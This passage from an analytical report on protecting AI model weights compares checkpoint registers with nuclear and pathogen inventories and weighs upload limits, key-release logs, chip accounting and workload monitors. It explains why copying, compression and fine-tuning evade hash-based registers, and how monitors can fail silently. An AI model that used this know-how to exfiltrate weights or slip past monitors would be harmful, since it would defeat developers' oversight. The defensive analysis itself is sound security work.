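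The departments have not adopted this part of the proposal, having finalised only the changes to the list of agents in December 2024. The agriculture department's final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), deals "solely" with removing agents, and CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) leaves the health department's other proposed changes to "a separate regulatory action". No such action seems to have followed, and in August 2026 the health department's definitions in the eCFR still did not include "discovery". The programme handles discoveries in the meantime, and two of its 14 notices to the FBI in 2024 concerned agents that were outside registered rooms or missing from the inventory.

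Even if the departments adopt the proposal, anyone who finds an old vial will have a reason to keep quiet about it. Possessing an unregistered agent can lead to civil or criminal penalties unless an exemption or exclusion applies, and APHIS wants the new form partly so that officials can assess violations. A finder could avoid the form and any penalties by sterilising the vial and telling nobody.

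A developer that sets up its own register could remove this incentive by promising not to punish anyone who reports an unlisted checkpoint before a search finds it, even if that person made the copy. A few careless researchers would escape discipline, but the developer would learn about copies that its software might never find, such as those on laptops and outside servers.

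## Why copying defeats the balance

A checkpoint register would not detect the theft that developers fear most, even if researchers reported every forgotten file, because a stolen copy leaves the original in place.

### One addition and one removal

The balance equation shows exactly what goes wrong. Suppose the opening stock was right and the measurements are perfect. The books can then differ from the count only if something entered or left without a record, so the inventory difference (ID) reduces to:

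ID = unrecorded removals − unrecorded additions

At a nuclear site, the last term is normally zero, apart from errors such as an unrecorded delivery. If a thief removes 5 kilograms, the ID is 5 kilograms, give or take measurement error.

Stealing a checkpoint creates one copy and removes one copy. Neither step is in the records, so the inventory difference (ID) is 1 − 1 = 0. It is still zero if the thief makes and removes a thousand copies. Better instruments could let a fuel plant notice smaller thefts, but a count of files is already exact, so there is no measurement to improve. Widening the accounting area wouldn't help either, because it would have to include the thief's computer.

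### Three copies and five events

Suppose a developer's register lists three copies of a hazardous checkpoint: on a research server, on a server that runs the public product, and in a backup store. At an inventory, staff look for each listed copy, recompute its hash, and search all the company's storage for files with the same hash. The table shows what they would find after each of five events, if the register was accurate beforehand and nothing else happened.

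| Event | Copies in the register | Listed copies present | Listed copies with the right hash | Matching files in the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Someone deletes a copy without recording it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone makes an unrecorded copy inside the company | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Someone alters one of the files | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone takes a copy outside | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
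| Someone derives a smaller model from the original | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the deletion shows up in a plain count of the listed copies. It is usually the least harmful of the five, since nobody outside has gained anything, unless the copy is missing because someone stole the drive.

If a file has been altered, all three copies are still in place and only the hash check detects the change. The cause might be a failing disk or an employee who swapped in a version without safeguards. Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models, had to consider tampering after intruders got into part of its systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had changed any public models. Tampering is a greater worry than theft for public models because anyone can already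 download them.

The extra copy inside the company appears only in the full search, as an ID of −1. It could be an early sign of theft, because a thief may copy the file to a little-used part of the network before sending it out. But if the software searches each server once a week and the extra copy exists for two hours, the chance of catching it is 2 in 168, or about 1 per cent. A thief who sends the file straight out never creates that copy.

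After a copy has left the developer's systems, the search finds the same registered files as if nothing had happened. The same is true after someone derives a smaller model, for instance by training it to imitate the original. Developers often do this deliberately, and their training software can add the new model to the register. If an employee does it secretly, the search may find a file that nobody can explain, but the file won't match anything in the register.

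### After a copy has gone

The strictest nuclear material accounting tests are designed to detect a loss of 5 formula kilograms. For checkpoints the corresponding amount is one copy, so a developer cannot safely ignore any loss.

A thief needs most of that copy, though. Each part of a model uses the output of the part before it, so half of the weights would almost certainly produce nonsense. Somebody who smuggled out 10 gigabytes a day would need 500 days to collect a 5-terabyte file, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. This is like an employee stealing a little uranium every month, except that the file on the server never shrinks.

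Recovering stolen material also proves less when the thief could have copied it. If a thief takes 3 kilograms of plutonium, police can weigh what they recover, and if it comes to 3 kilograms, they know the thief has none left. If they seize a drive with stolen weights on it, they know only that the thief no longer has that drive. Pathogens are in between, because whoever stole a vial may have grown more before the police arrived.

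In 2023, Meta was giving researchers its LLaMA model on request, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them. The leak matters little today because Meta later published stronger models. So a leak can be irreversible without being dangerous forever, and the danger is greatest before comparable models become public.

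No one can prove that a stolen copy is gone, either. A developer can test whether someone has the file by asking for the hash of a random section, but a person who has it can give a wrong answer. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a government says it has handed over all its plutonium, but they can compare the amount with what its reactors could have produced. Nothing comparable limits the number of copies a thief could have made. If the thief took only an encrypted copy and never got the key, however, the developer can destroy the key, which leaves the stolen copies unreadable.

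### Files that no detector can find

Inspectors at a border or a plant gate can look for radiation. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that some used reactor fuel is self-protecting, since anyone who handled it without shielding would quickly receive a lethal dose, but that no available technology can detect pathogens at a distance. Checkpoints are similarly hard to detect. A drive that contains a dangerous model looks and weighs the same as one full of films, and after encryption its contents look like random numbers.

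Nuclear material's detection advantage over AI models is smaller than it sounds. Highly enriched uranium gives off weak radiation, which a modest amount of lead can hide. Moving several terabytes over a network takes time and leaves traces, so a developer is more likely to notice the transfer than a border guard is to find a drive holding the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the interest in tracking chips and training runs partly to the space they take up and the large amount of power they use. A finished model doesn't need that space or power until somebody runs it.

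Hashes are also fragile, since saving a model at lower precision changes its hash. Software that compared the weights themselves would still recognise a stolen copy that had only been rounded this way, because its weights stay close to the originals. The weights usually still resemble the originals after a little further training. But a smaller model trained to imitate the stolen one has its own weights, and comparing the files would probably not reveal the link.

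In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to come from Mistral. The company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked version of an older model, compressed by rounding its weights. A register that listed only the original file's hash would not have matched the leaked copy.

Changing a stolen model takes little effort. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI lets customers train its models further, so the researchers could do this without stealing the model. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards. A thief could therefore have an unrestricted model within minutes, and its hash wouldn't be in any records.

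Someone may even copy a model's abilities without touching the weights, by asking the public product many questions and training another model on the answers. Gomes suggests watermarks, fingerprints (ways to recognise a model from its behaviour or weights) and registries of where models came from as defences. These could help a developer show that a suspicious model derives from its own, but only once somebody has found that model.

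### Thefts and leaks in 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. The closest incidents since then were two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. Its first public notice, three days later, reported no sign that the intruder had reached any models, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 24 October attackers got in again through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines and ran their own program there.

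On 9 November, Fireworks revised its account to say that, for a limited set of customer accounts, the attackers had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) connects this statement with the early October breach. The secrets are passwords and similar credentials that programs use. "Incomplete models" could mean that the attackers got only part of a file, which might be useless, or a whole checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which would probably work. 杨 reads the phrase as unfinished weights.

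It is also unclear whether the attackers kept copies of the models. Fireworks confirmed that the attackers had gained access, but nobody can tell from the originals whether they were copied. Only logs of what the attackers read and sent could settle that, and 杨 lists stronger logging among several measures.

The breach was probably more serious for the customers' businesses than for public safety. Notion, a software company, used Fireworks to run openly published models, and many of the affected models may have been customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. The attackers also seem to have wanted access they could resell rather than the models themselves, since Fireworks linked the breaches to "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. According to Greig, Google's investigators have seen this run up charges of more than $100,000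 in a single day.

No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights, but other internal files have leaked. In March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about its unreleased Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). This mistake is easy to make with any file, and a similar setting on a server that held weights would have published them.

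In April Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating reports that outsiders had used Mythos through a contractor's systems. 24tv.ua's *Скандал вокруг Anthropic* says that the group combined one member's access as a contractor's employee with details from a leak at Mercor, a company that helps train AI models, to work out where Mythos was running. They could talk to the model but reportedly did not have its weights. Anthropic could end that kind of access by closing an account, but nobody could have recalled a copy of the weights.

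Anthropic evidently regards weight theft as a serious risk. It reported in its stock-market listing filing that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft of its weights and other intellectual property, according to UA.News' *Anthropic зупинила навчання ШІ-моделі більш ніж на місяць*.

A lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. A missing drum of uranium eventually shows up as a shortfall in someone's accounts, but a stolen copy of a checkpoint leaves no shortfall, so the developer may learn of the theft only when the model turns up somewhere.

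### The argument about counting vials

Biologists had much the same argument over select agents. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the programme's rules. It thought laboratories should know which agents they had and where, for security and so that emergency crews would know what was in the building. But it saw little value in tracking the number of vials.

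The committee reasoned that a single microorganism can start a new culture. A thief could take an undetectable amount from one vial and grow a large quantity within hours or a day, and the number of vials in the freezer would not change. With enough food, a fast-growing bacterium that divides every 30 minutes has about 17 million descendants after 12 hours. One microlitre from a one-millilitre vial is a thousandth of the contents, too little for anyone to notice by eye, but it may contain a million cells if the vial is concentrated.

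The National Research Council concluded that counting vials gives "a false sense of security" and recommended that the government stop requiring it. Laboratories would instead record which agents they had, where they stored them, who had access and when, and what they meant to use them for. They would still record the amounts of toxins, and count vials when an agent moved between laboratories.

The committee would have gone beyond the current rules by extending these records to working material, including dishes and infected animals, which the inventory leaves out. For a checkpoint, that would mean recording who can access each running copy, even if nobody tracks the number of copies from hour to hour.

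Controlling access has its own weakness, because the most likely thief is someone with permission. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, even a perfect access list would have included him. The committee considered having a second person watch anyone who handled an agent. Directors of the main high-containment laboratories objected that an idle observer would distract and stress workers and make accidents more likely. A panel of Defense Department advisers found that neither observers nor video monitoring worked well as laboratories then used them. The committee doubted that even a careful observer would spot the theft of a tiny amount.

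The government later singled out a top tier of the most dangerous agents for extra security, as the committee had also recommended, but it kept the inventory counts. The select-agent programme doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the committee. It has defended inventory checks in general terms, as a test of a laboratory's controls and part of the programme's security mandate.

Counting checkpoints doesn't make theft harder in the way that counting vials does. If nobody counted vials, an employee could pocket one unnoticed. When vials are counted, a thief who wants to avoid detection has to open one, take a sample and keep it alive, which takes some skill and leaves more time to be caught. Someone stealing a checkpoint has no reason to take the original file, since copying it is easier, so counting copies doesn't prevent the easiest kind of theft.

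The counts have also helped laboratories find material they didn't know they had, as in the 2009 search at Fort Detrick. The committee could accept that search, since it also wanted laboratories to know which agents were in their freezers. It objected to the next step, recording that a box contains 14 vials and later checking that it still does.

### Growing a pathogen and running a model

Being able to multiply a pathogen or an AI checkpoint is only part of being able to use it, and the two differ in this respect. Bacteria need little more than warmth and nutrients, and the National Research Council describes pathogens as easy and fairly cheap to produce. Viruses are harder because they grow only inside living cells. Repeated growth can also weaken a strain, while a file stays identical however many times it is copied.

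The hard part with a pathogen often comes after growing it. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The cult had grown large amounts, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

A thief can copy a stolen checkpoint for almost nothing, but running it at full size is expensive. A leading AI chip has roughly 200 gigabytes of memory, so a 5-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips, or in practice four servers with eight chips each. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the four servers cost about $100 an hour. If the weights are 16-bit numbers, rounding them to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, so the model fits on one server for about $24 an hour, with some loss of quality. If the developer's design is secret, the thief may also have to reconstruct the software that runs the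 model.

These rough figures suggest that the cost would stop a casual thief but not a criminal group or a government. Gomes notes that most countries and organisations cannot host the most advanced models, and cites a study that found rentable AI chips in public data centres in only 30 countries. But a thief in any country could rent those chips over the internet unless the provider checks its customers. Criminals who hijack companies' cloud accounts might not pay for the chips at all. At Fireworks, the attackers had already run their own program on somebody else's machines.

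Growing bacteria was never very hard, but running a large AI model takes expensive hardware, and that barrier is also getting lower. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. That overstates the change for a thief, because much of the saving came from newer and smaller models, and a stolen file stays the same size unless someone compresses it. Hardware costs alone fell by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, running the same file would cost about a sixth as much after five years. Compressed versions of smaller published models already run on home computers.

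Running a model also does not cause harm by itself. A user who gets good advice from a model on making a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work. Cyberattacks leave less for the user to do, because the model can do much of the work.

### The case for keeping a register anyway

Neither RAND's advice to keep few copies nor the Code of Practice's registry relies on counting to detect theft, so supporters of a register can accept the whole argument about copying and still argue for one.

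One benefit of a register is that it lets a developer limit the number of copies, which requires knowing how many exist. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least one is about 3 per cent with three copies and about 33 per cent with 40. The difference would be smaller if all the copies shared a weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens every server.

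A register can also give each copy a custodian, as nuclear sites do when one person signs for a vault. The custodian would have to explain why the copy exists and agree to its deletion once it is no longer needed. If the logs showed a program reading the file at three in the morning, staff would know whom to ask. Without a custodian, an old copy on a shared server tends to stay there because nobody is responsible for deleting it.

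The largest practical benefit of listing copies and searching for unlisted ones may be that it exposes forgotten files. A thief may prefer a copy that a researcher left on a test machine two years ago to one under guard. The search can't recover stolen copies, but it reduces what the next thief can reach.

After a break-in, investigators could use the register to see what the attackers might have taken. Fireworks took about a month to establish that attackers had reached its customers' models. According to Greig, Notion learned of the incident on 2 November but did not learn until 6 November that its customers' data might be involved. A second breach during the investigation probably accounts for part of the delay. A current list of which files were on which machines, including those of outside cloud providers, would have narrowed the possibilities on the first day. For a hazardous checkpoint,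 that list would also show whether the attackers had reached the ordinary version or the one that refuses nothing.

All of this requires a good register that includes copies on rented machines and test servers, which are easy to leave out. The committee's warning about false security also applies, because managers who hear after each inventory that every copy is accounted for may come to believe that nobody has stolen one.

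## What can be counted instead: data leaving, keys and computing hardware

When somebody copies a checkpoint, the developer still has the same number of files. But the thief has to get the copy out of the developer's network or building, needs a key if the file is encrypted, and needs chips to run the model. A developer can measure data leaving, keys released and chips used. A nuclear site looks for a shortage of material, whereas a developer would look for a surplus, such as more data sent or more keys released than its records explain.

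### Data leaving the network

Most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small enough to send in seconds, but model weights are much larger. The idea of using their size as a defence goes back at least to Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If a developer limits outbound traffic from the network that holds its weights to 10 megabits per second, sending one terabyte (8 million megabits) would take 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, and sending 5 terabytes would take more than a year.

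The delay gives the security team more chances to notice the theft. If the team has a 5 per cent chance of detecting it on any given day, a thief has about a 62 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 9 days, but less than a 1 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 93 days.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would build this limit into the hardware. The draft, from a non-profit task force, covers RAND's security level 5 and aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who don't necessarily endorse it. Systems that read the weights directly would be in a "weight enclave", an isolated section of a network that has no outside connections. Hardware would cap how fast data can leave the enclave, so the cap would hold even if an intruder controlled the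 software undetected.

Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. That could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. Their cap also works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave. Developers could use less of the allowance by processing results inside the enclave, for example by sending out a model's answer without its intermediate reasoning.

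The draft also recommends "bandwidth accounting". One way to do this would be a balance similar to the one at a fuel plant:

unexplained outflow = data measured at the boundary − data that approved programs recorded sending

Suppose the boundary counter shows 40 gigabytes leaving a research network in a day, and the programs' records account for 39.2. The other 0.8 gigabytes may be repeated transmissions and the addressing information that networks add to every message. After the developer subtracts the usual amount of this overhead, the unexplained amount should vary around zero from day to day, as an inventory difference does. If its standard deviation is 0.5 gigabytes, an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound at 1.5 gigabytes.

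A thief sending out a terabyte in three months would have to move about 11 gigabytes a day, which would set off the alarm on the first day. At 1 gigabyte a day the theft would take almost three years and stay below the daily alarm, but a running total would reveal it after three days, when the unexplained total would be about 3 gigabytes against a limit of 3 × 0.5 × √3, or 2.6 gigabytes. As at a nuclear site, the people who run the process shouldn't also control the measurements.

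The balance covers only unexplained traffic. Stolen data disguised as a program's normal output would count as explained, so the developer also needs a cap on total traffic.

### What weakens an outbound limit

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that model weights can be compressed much further than developers usually assume if the thief is willing to repair the model afterwards. A developer should therefore set its limit on outgoing data according to the smallest version of the model that would still be useful.

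Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem for a public product. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which covers theft through the servers that answer customers, lists two advantages for the defender, the size of the weights and the predictable kind of work the servers do. The thief's main advantage is that customers expect to make an enormous number of requests every day, which gives the servers a reason to send a lot of data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* adds, in a reply to a reader, that a developer's total outflow in normal business is reasonably likely to be similar in size to the weights.

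If 100 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, about 1,700 words, the servers send a terabyte daily. Any limit on outgoing data would then have to allow an average of at least 93 megabits per second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in a day. Images and speech would require a much higher limit.

Compressing the answers would reduce the bandwidth needed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. In the example, the daily terabyte would shrink to 30 gigabytes, which would need an average of 2.8 megabits per second. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

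They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten replies, or ten bits, have to cross the boundary. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed but a larger model could solve, and on harder tests it solved 7 to 38 per cent. Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23 per cent of such problems with the large model's replies and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions. Customers who pay for the large model would probably not accept this as a replacement, though it might suit some internal uses.

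A limit on outbound data also doesn't stop someone from stealing a drive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* does not cover device theft or uploads through an employee's laptop. The older tracking systems fit drives well because drives are physical objects. A developer can number and seal each one, have two people sign it out, and ask the receiving site to confirm its arrival, as nuclear sites do with containers.

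Anthropic announced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, that it had started to limit outbound data. *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls these controls "preliminary". Anthropic's systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that somebody is taking model weights, and the company expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. The post gives no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't work out how many days they would delay a theft. Anthropic adds that introducing the controls forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks in general. Staff at a nuclear plant similarly learn how material is leaving when they first have to measure its waste.

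### Key releases

Encrypted weights are useless without a key, which is a short secret number. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, running a model requires full access to the weights, so they have to be decrypted somewhere. Confidential computing confines decryption to protected hardware. A machine has to request the key each time it needs a checkpoint, and the developer can count these requests.

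A release could work as follows:

1. The machine starts, and a component built into the AI chip measures the software that has loaded. It signs the result with an identity key that the manufacturer put into the chip. This signed report is called an attestation.
2. A separate key server checks the signature, and checks that the chip and its software are on the approved list.
3. Two people approve the release, one of them the checkpoint's named custodian.
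4. The server sends the key in a form that only that chip can open.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, and the server records the release.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft includes most of these parts. Operations on weights would need two people, including at least one custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer could enforce this by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. Chips would keep their keys in a component that the surrounding computer can't read, and would check each other's identity before exchanging data.

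Requiring two signatures for every key release would be impractical for a public product, because its machines start and stop all day. The two signers could instead approve a standing rule, such as permission for one checkpoint to run on 500 listed machines for 30 days, and the key server could release keys automatically under that rule. A helpful-only checkpoint, which few people need, could still require both signatures every time.

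The record would list the checkpoint, the chip, the software version, the time, the purpose and the names of those who approved. It can be compared with a second record, kept by the software that assigns jobs to machines. If that software started a checkpoint on 40 machines in a day, and three of them crashed and restarted, the key server should have released 43 keys. If its log shows 44, one machine received the weights for no known reason, and staff know which machine and when. The tolerance should be zero because these counts have no measurement error.

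Keys can also help a register tell copies of a checkpoint apart. The copies are identical, so they all have the same hash. If the developer encrypts each stored copy with a different key, the encrypted files differ, and each key release refers to one particular copy. The register would hold two hashes for each copy, one of the encrypted file and one of the weights inside it. Someone who stole an encrypted backup would need that backup's own key to read the weights.

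However, keys are data, like checkpoints, so copying one leaves no gap in the inventory. A key is also only a few dozen bytes long, so an outbound limit would not slow its transfer. Counting key releases is therefore informative only if no readable key ever exists outside protected hardware. The record shows which machine could read the weights but not what it did with them afterwards. For that, the developer depends on the chip's protections and the outbound account.

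### What is available in 2026

Some of these controls are already in use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two people must authorise access to its weights. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026), the cloud company Corvex launched a commercial product in March 2026 that checks a machine's hardware before decrypting a model on it. The product uses security features in Nvidia's and Intel's chips, and keeps the weights encrypted in the chip's memory so that the cloud provider can't read them. These are the vendor's claims, and they don't show how the product would withstand a determined attacker.

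According to the draft standard for level 5, Nvidia's current Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to protect memory and check code, when the AI chip should be able to protect itself. Manufacturers' security claims also generally exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the missing security features take years to develop and that developers have to press chip makers for them while the chips are still being designed. The purpose-built module for weights that RAND recommended in 2024 is further off.

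A developer could therefore start recording key releases now and get a useful account of ordinary use and mistakes. The record would be much weaker evidence if the adversary were a state that can tamper with the hardware.

### Accounting for chips

AI chips resemble nuclear material more closely than weights or keys do. A chip can be in only one place, it can't be copied like a file, and few companies can make one. Inspectors can record serial numbers, count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, these measures are feasible immediately wherever inspectors have access.

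A future chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away from it. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's private key, because anyone with the key could answer from somewhere else.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. To address this, the paper proposes "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done, outsiders check the register, and the data centre then shows that the remaining chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

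Suppose two countries have agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre has 100,000 chips. In 30 days it has 100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours available. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the whole data centre could do it in a month. The operator declares the following:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
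|---|---|
| Permitted training | 40 |
| Answering customers | 24 |
| Idle or under repair | 6 |
| Total declared | 70 |
| Available | 72 |
| Unexplained | 2 |

If the inspectors accept every line, 2 million chip-hours remain unexplained for the month, about 3 per cent of what the forbidden run would need. If the same gap recurred every month, it would add up to a full run in just under three years, and 35 such data centres working together could reach that total in one month. As with uranium, the inspectors have to add up the differences over time and across sites.

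Inspectors also have to test the declarations. An operator could hide work by claiming that a permitted job took more chip time than it did, just as a nuclear site could hide a theft by overstating its stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several checks. Inspectors could repeat parts of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also estimate how long the job should take on that hardware, and compare its expected electricity use with power meter readings. A mismatch in any of these checks would be a discrepancy, as would an unregistered chip, a missing registered chip, or unexplained chip time.

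The accounting covers only data centres the inspectors know about, so Baker and colleagues also want evidence that no country has hidden ones. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could help with that, and need little new technology. Baker and colleagues, whose RAND working paper drew on 18 expert interviews, warn that the methods based on chips and sensors can probably be circumvented until researchers solve a list of open problems.

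One physical restriction would serve both kinds of accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still generate text for customers but would be of little use in a very large training run. The slow connection would also delay any attempt to send out the weights.

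### How well the sensors work

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates how ready the tools are. Two are usable now. Cloud companies' billing records show which customers used which chips and for how long, but each company's records cover only its own customers. Data centres already meter their electricity, but the readings alone can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation. Chips that count their own operations in a way the owner can't falsify still need research. The paper cites one estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years before enough of the new chips are in use. It argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. As with the IAEA's methods, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence.

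A more recent experiment tested whether a sensor outside the chip can confirm what an operator declares. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognize the declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything different. It had seen no examples of training, but on the test day it detected all 188 episodes hidden among the declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

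Those are good results for a single chip running a small model. But if each of 100,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need to combine the readings or set a much stricter alarm threshold. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusts the hidden work to evade it.

The experiment's most useful lesson is that such a monitor can fail in two ways, which Kimpson calls loud and silent. When the program had never seen one kind of declared work, it raised alarms almost constantly, so anyone could tell that something was wrong. With a differently flawed set of reference recordings, it raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors can look for a silent failure by running some training on purpose. The working monitor flagged all of this training and the broken one flagged 0.17 per cent,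 although the test doesn't expose every bad reference.

### Why chips reveal little about a stolen file

Chip accounting suits large activities. Baker and colleagues limit their paper to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model or serving it to millions of customers.

A thief who runs a stolen checkpoint uses far fewer chips. A 5-terabyte model needs about 32, or roughly 23,000 chip-hours a month. In the example above, that is about 1 per cent of the chip time already unexplained, so the inspectors would have no reason to notice it. The chips would probably be in another data centre anyway. Chip accounting could reveal large-scale use of a stolen model, for instance if a company with no declared training suddenly served millions of people, but by then the theft might be months old.

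For a developer's own register, chip records mainly serve to check the key log. They show which machines were busy, and the developer would need to explain any machine that ran a large model without a key release or an assigned job.

### An illustrative discrepancy procedure

The following procedure for a checkpoint register is an illustration that no regulator or developer has adopted, and its deadlines are judgements. The one-hour and 24-hour calls come from the nuclear rules. The immediate report of a loss and the 48-hour deadline for starting a recount come from the select-agent rules.

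| Mismatch | People to tell, and when | Access to freeze | What to recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed copy is gone, and a deletion log identifies it | The register team, by the next working day | None | That checkpoint's entry |
| A copy is missing without a log, or an unlisted copy turns up | The security team at once, and its head within 24 hours | The unlisted copy, and all new copying of that checkpoint | Every copy of the checkpoint, including backups and rented machines, starting within 48 hours |
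| A copy has the wrong hash | The security team and everyone using that copy, at once | That copy | The hashes of all copies made from it or stored on the same system |
| The key server released a key that matches no job | The security team and the custodian at once, and a senior executive outside research within an hour | The machine that received the key, and further releases for that checkpoint | All key releases since the last clean balance, and outbound data since the release |
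| Unexplained outbound data exceeds its limit | The security team at once, and the same executive within an hour | The outbound connection, automatically | Outbound records, key releases and copies on that network since the last clean balance |
| A drive is missing, or there is evidence of theft | The executive, an outside authority and the police, within an hour | All use of the checkpoint except by investigators | Every checkpoint that the same people or machines could reach |

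Software can count copies and keys exactly, so the tolerance for discrepancies in those counts is zero. Only outbound data has a statistical limit, as loose nuclear material does. The recount would include computing a new hash of each file, since RAND also advises developers to verify the integrity of their weights regularly.

Suppose the daily comparison at 9 a.m. shows that a machine received a key at 2 a.m. but had no job. The security team tells the custodian, cuts off the machine and stops further key releases for that checkpoint. It then calculates the most data that could have left the network. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, that is 31.5 gigabytes in seven hours, or about 3 per cent of a one-terabyte checkpoint and just under a third of a version compressed to a tenth of that size. The boundary counter shows that only 4 gigabytes left, so nobody can have sent out the whole model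 by that route. The team also checks the room's entry log and counts the drives.

By the afternoon, staff find that the machine restarted after a memory fault and that the job software failed to record the restart. The hardware's fault log shows a fault on the same machine in the same minute. This evidence is enough to close the case because someone other than the job software's owners can confirm it. The incident stays in the register even though it was harmless, and the developer repairs the job software so that it records the next restart.

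If nobody had found the cause by nine on Wednesday, the developer would have had to tell someone outside the company. It would need to choose that contact in advance. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better sharing of information about incidents second in importance, and shared plans for responding to them third in cost-effectiveness, which suggests that neither is well developed. The developer could also tell outside evaluators, if their contracts cover the register.

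Staff will hesitate to freeze access if every alarm takes a popular product offline. In the key-release case, machines that already run the model could continue for up to 24 hours while the team investigates, but none could restart, so the service would gradually lose capacity. If there is an unexplained outflow, the team should close the connection before investigating. Two people should have to agree before access resumes, one of them from outside the team that uses the model.

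The seven-hour gap in the example is also too long. The comparison is a few lines of software, and running it every hour would reduce the worst case from 31.5 gigabytes to 4.5. The developer should also test it, as Kimpson tested the current monitor. Once or twice a year, without warning the people on duty, someone could request a key without a job or send a large harmless file across the boundary. If no alarm sounds, the months of clean balances before the test are much weaker evidence than they seemed.
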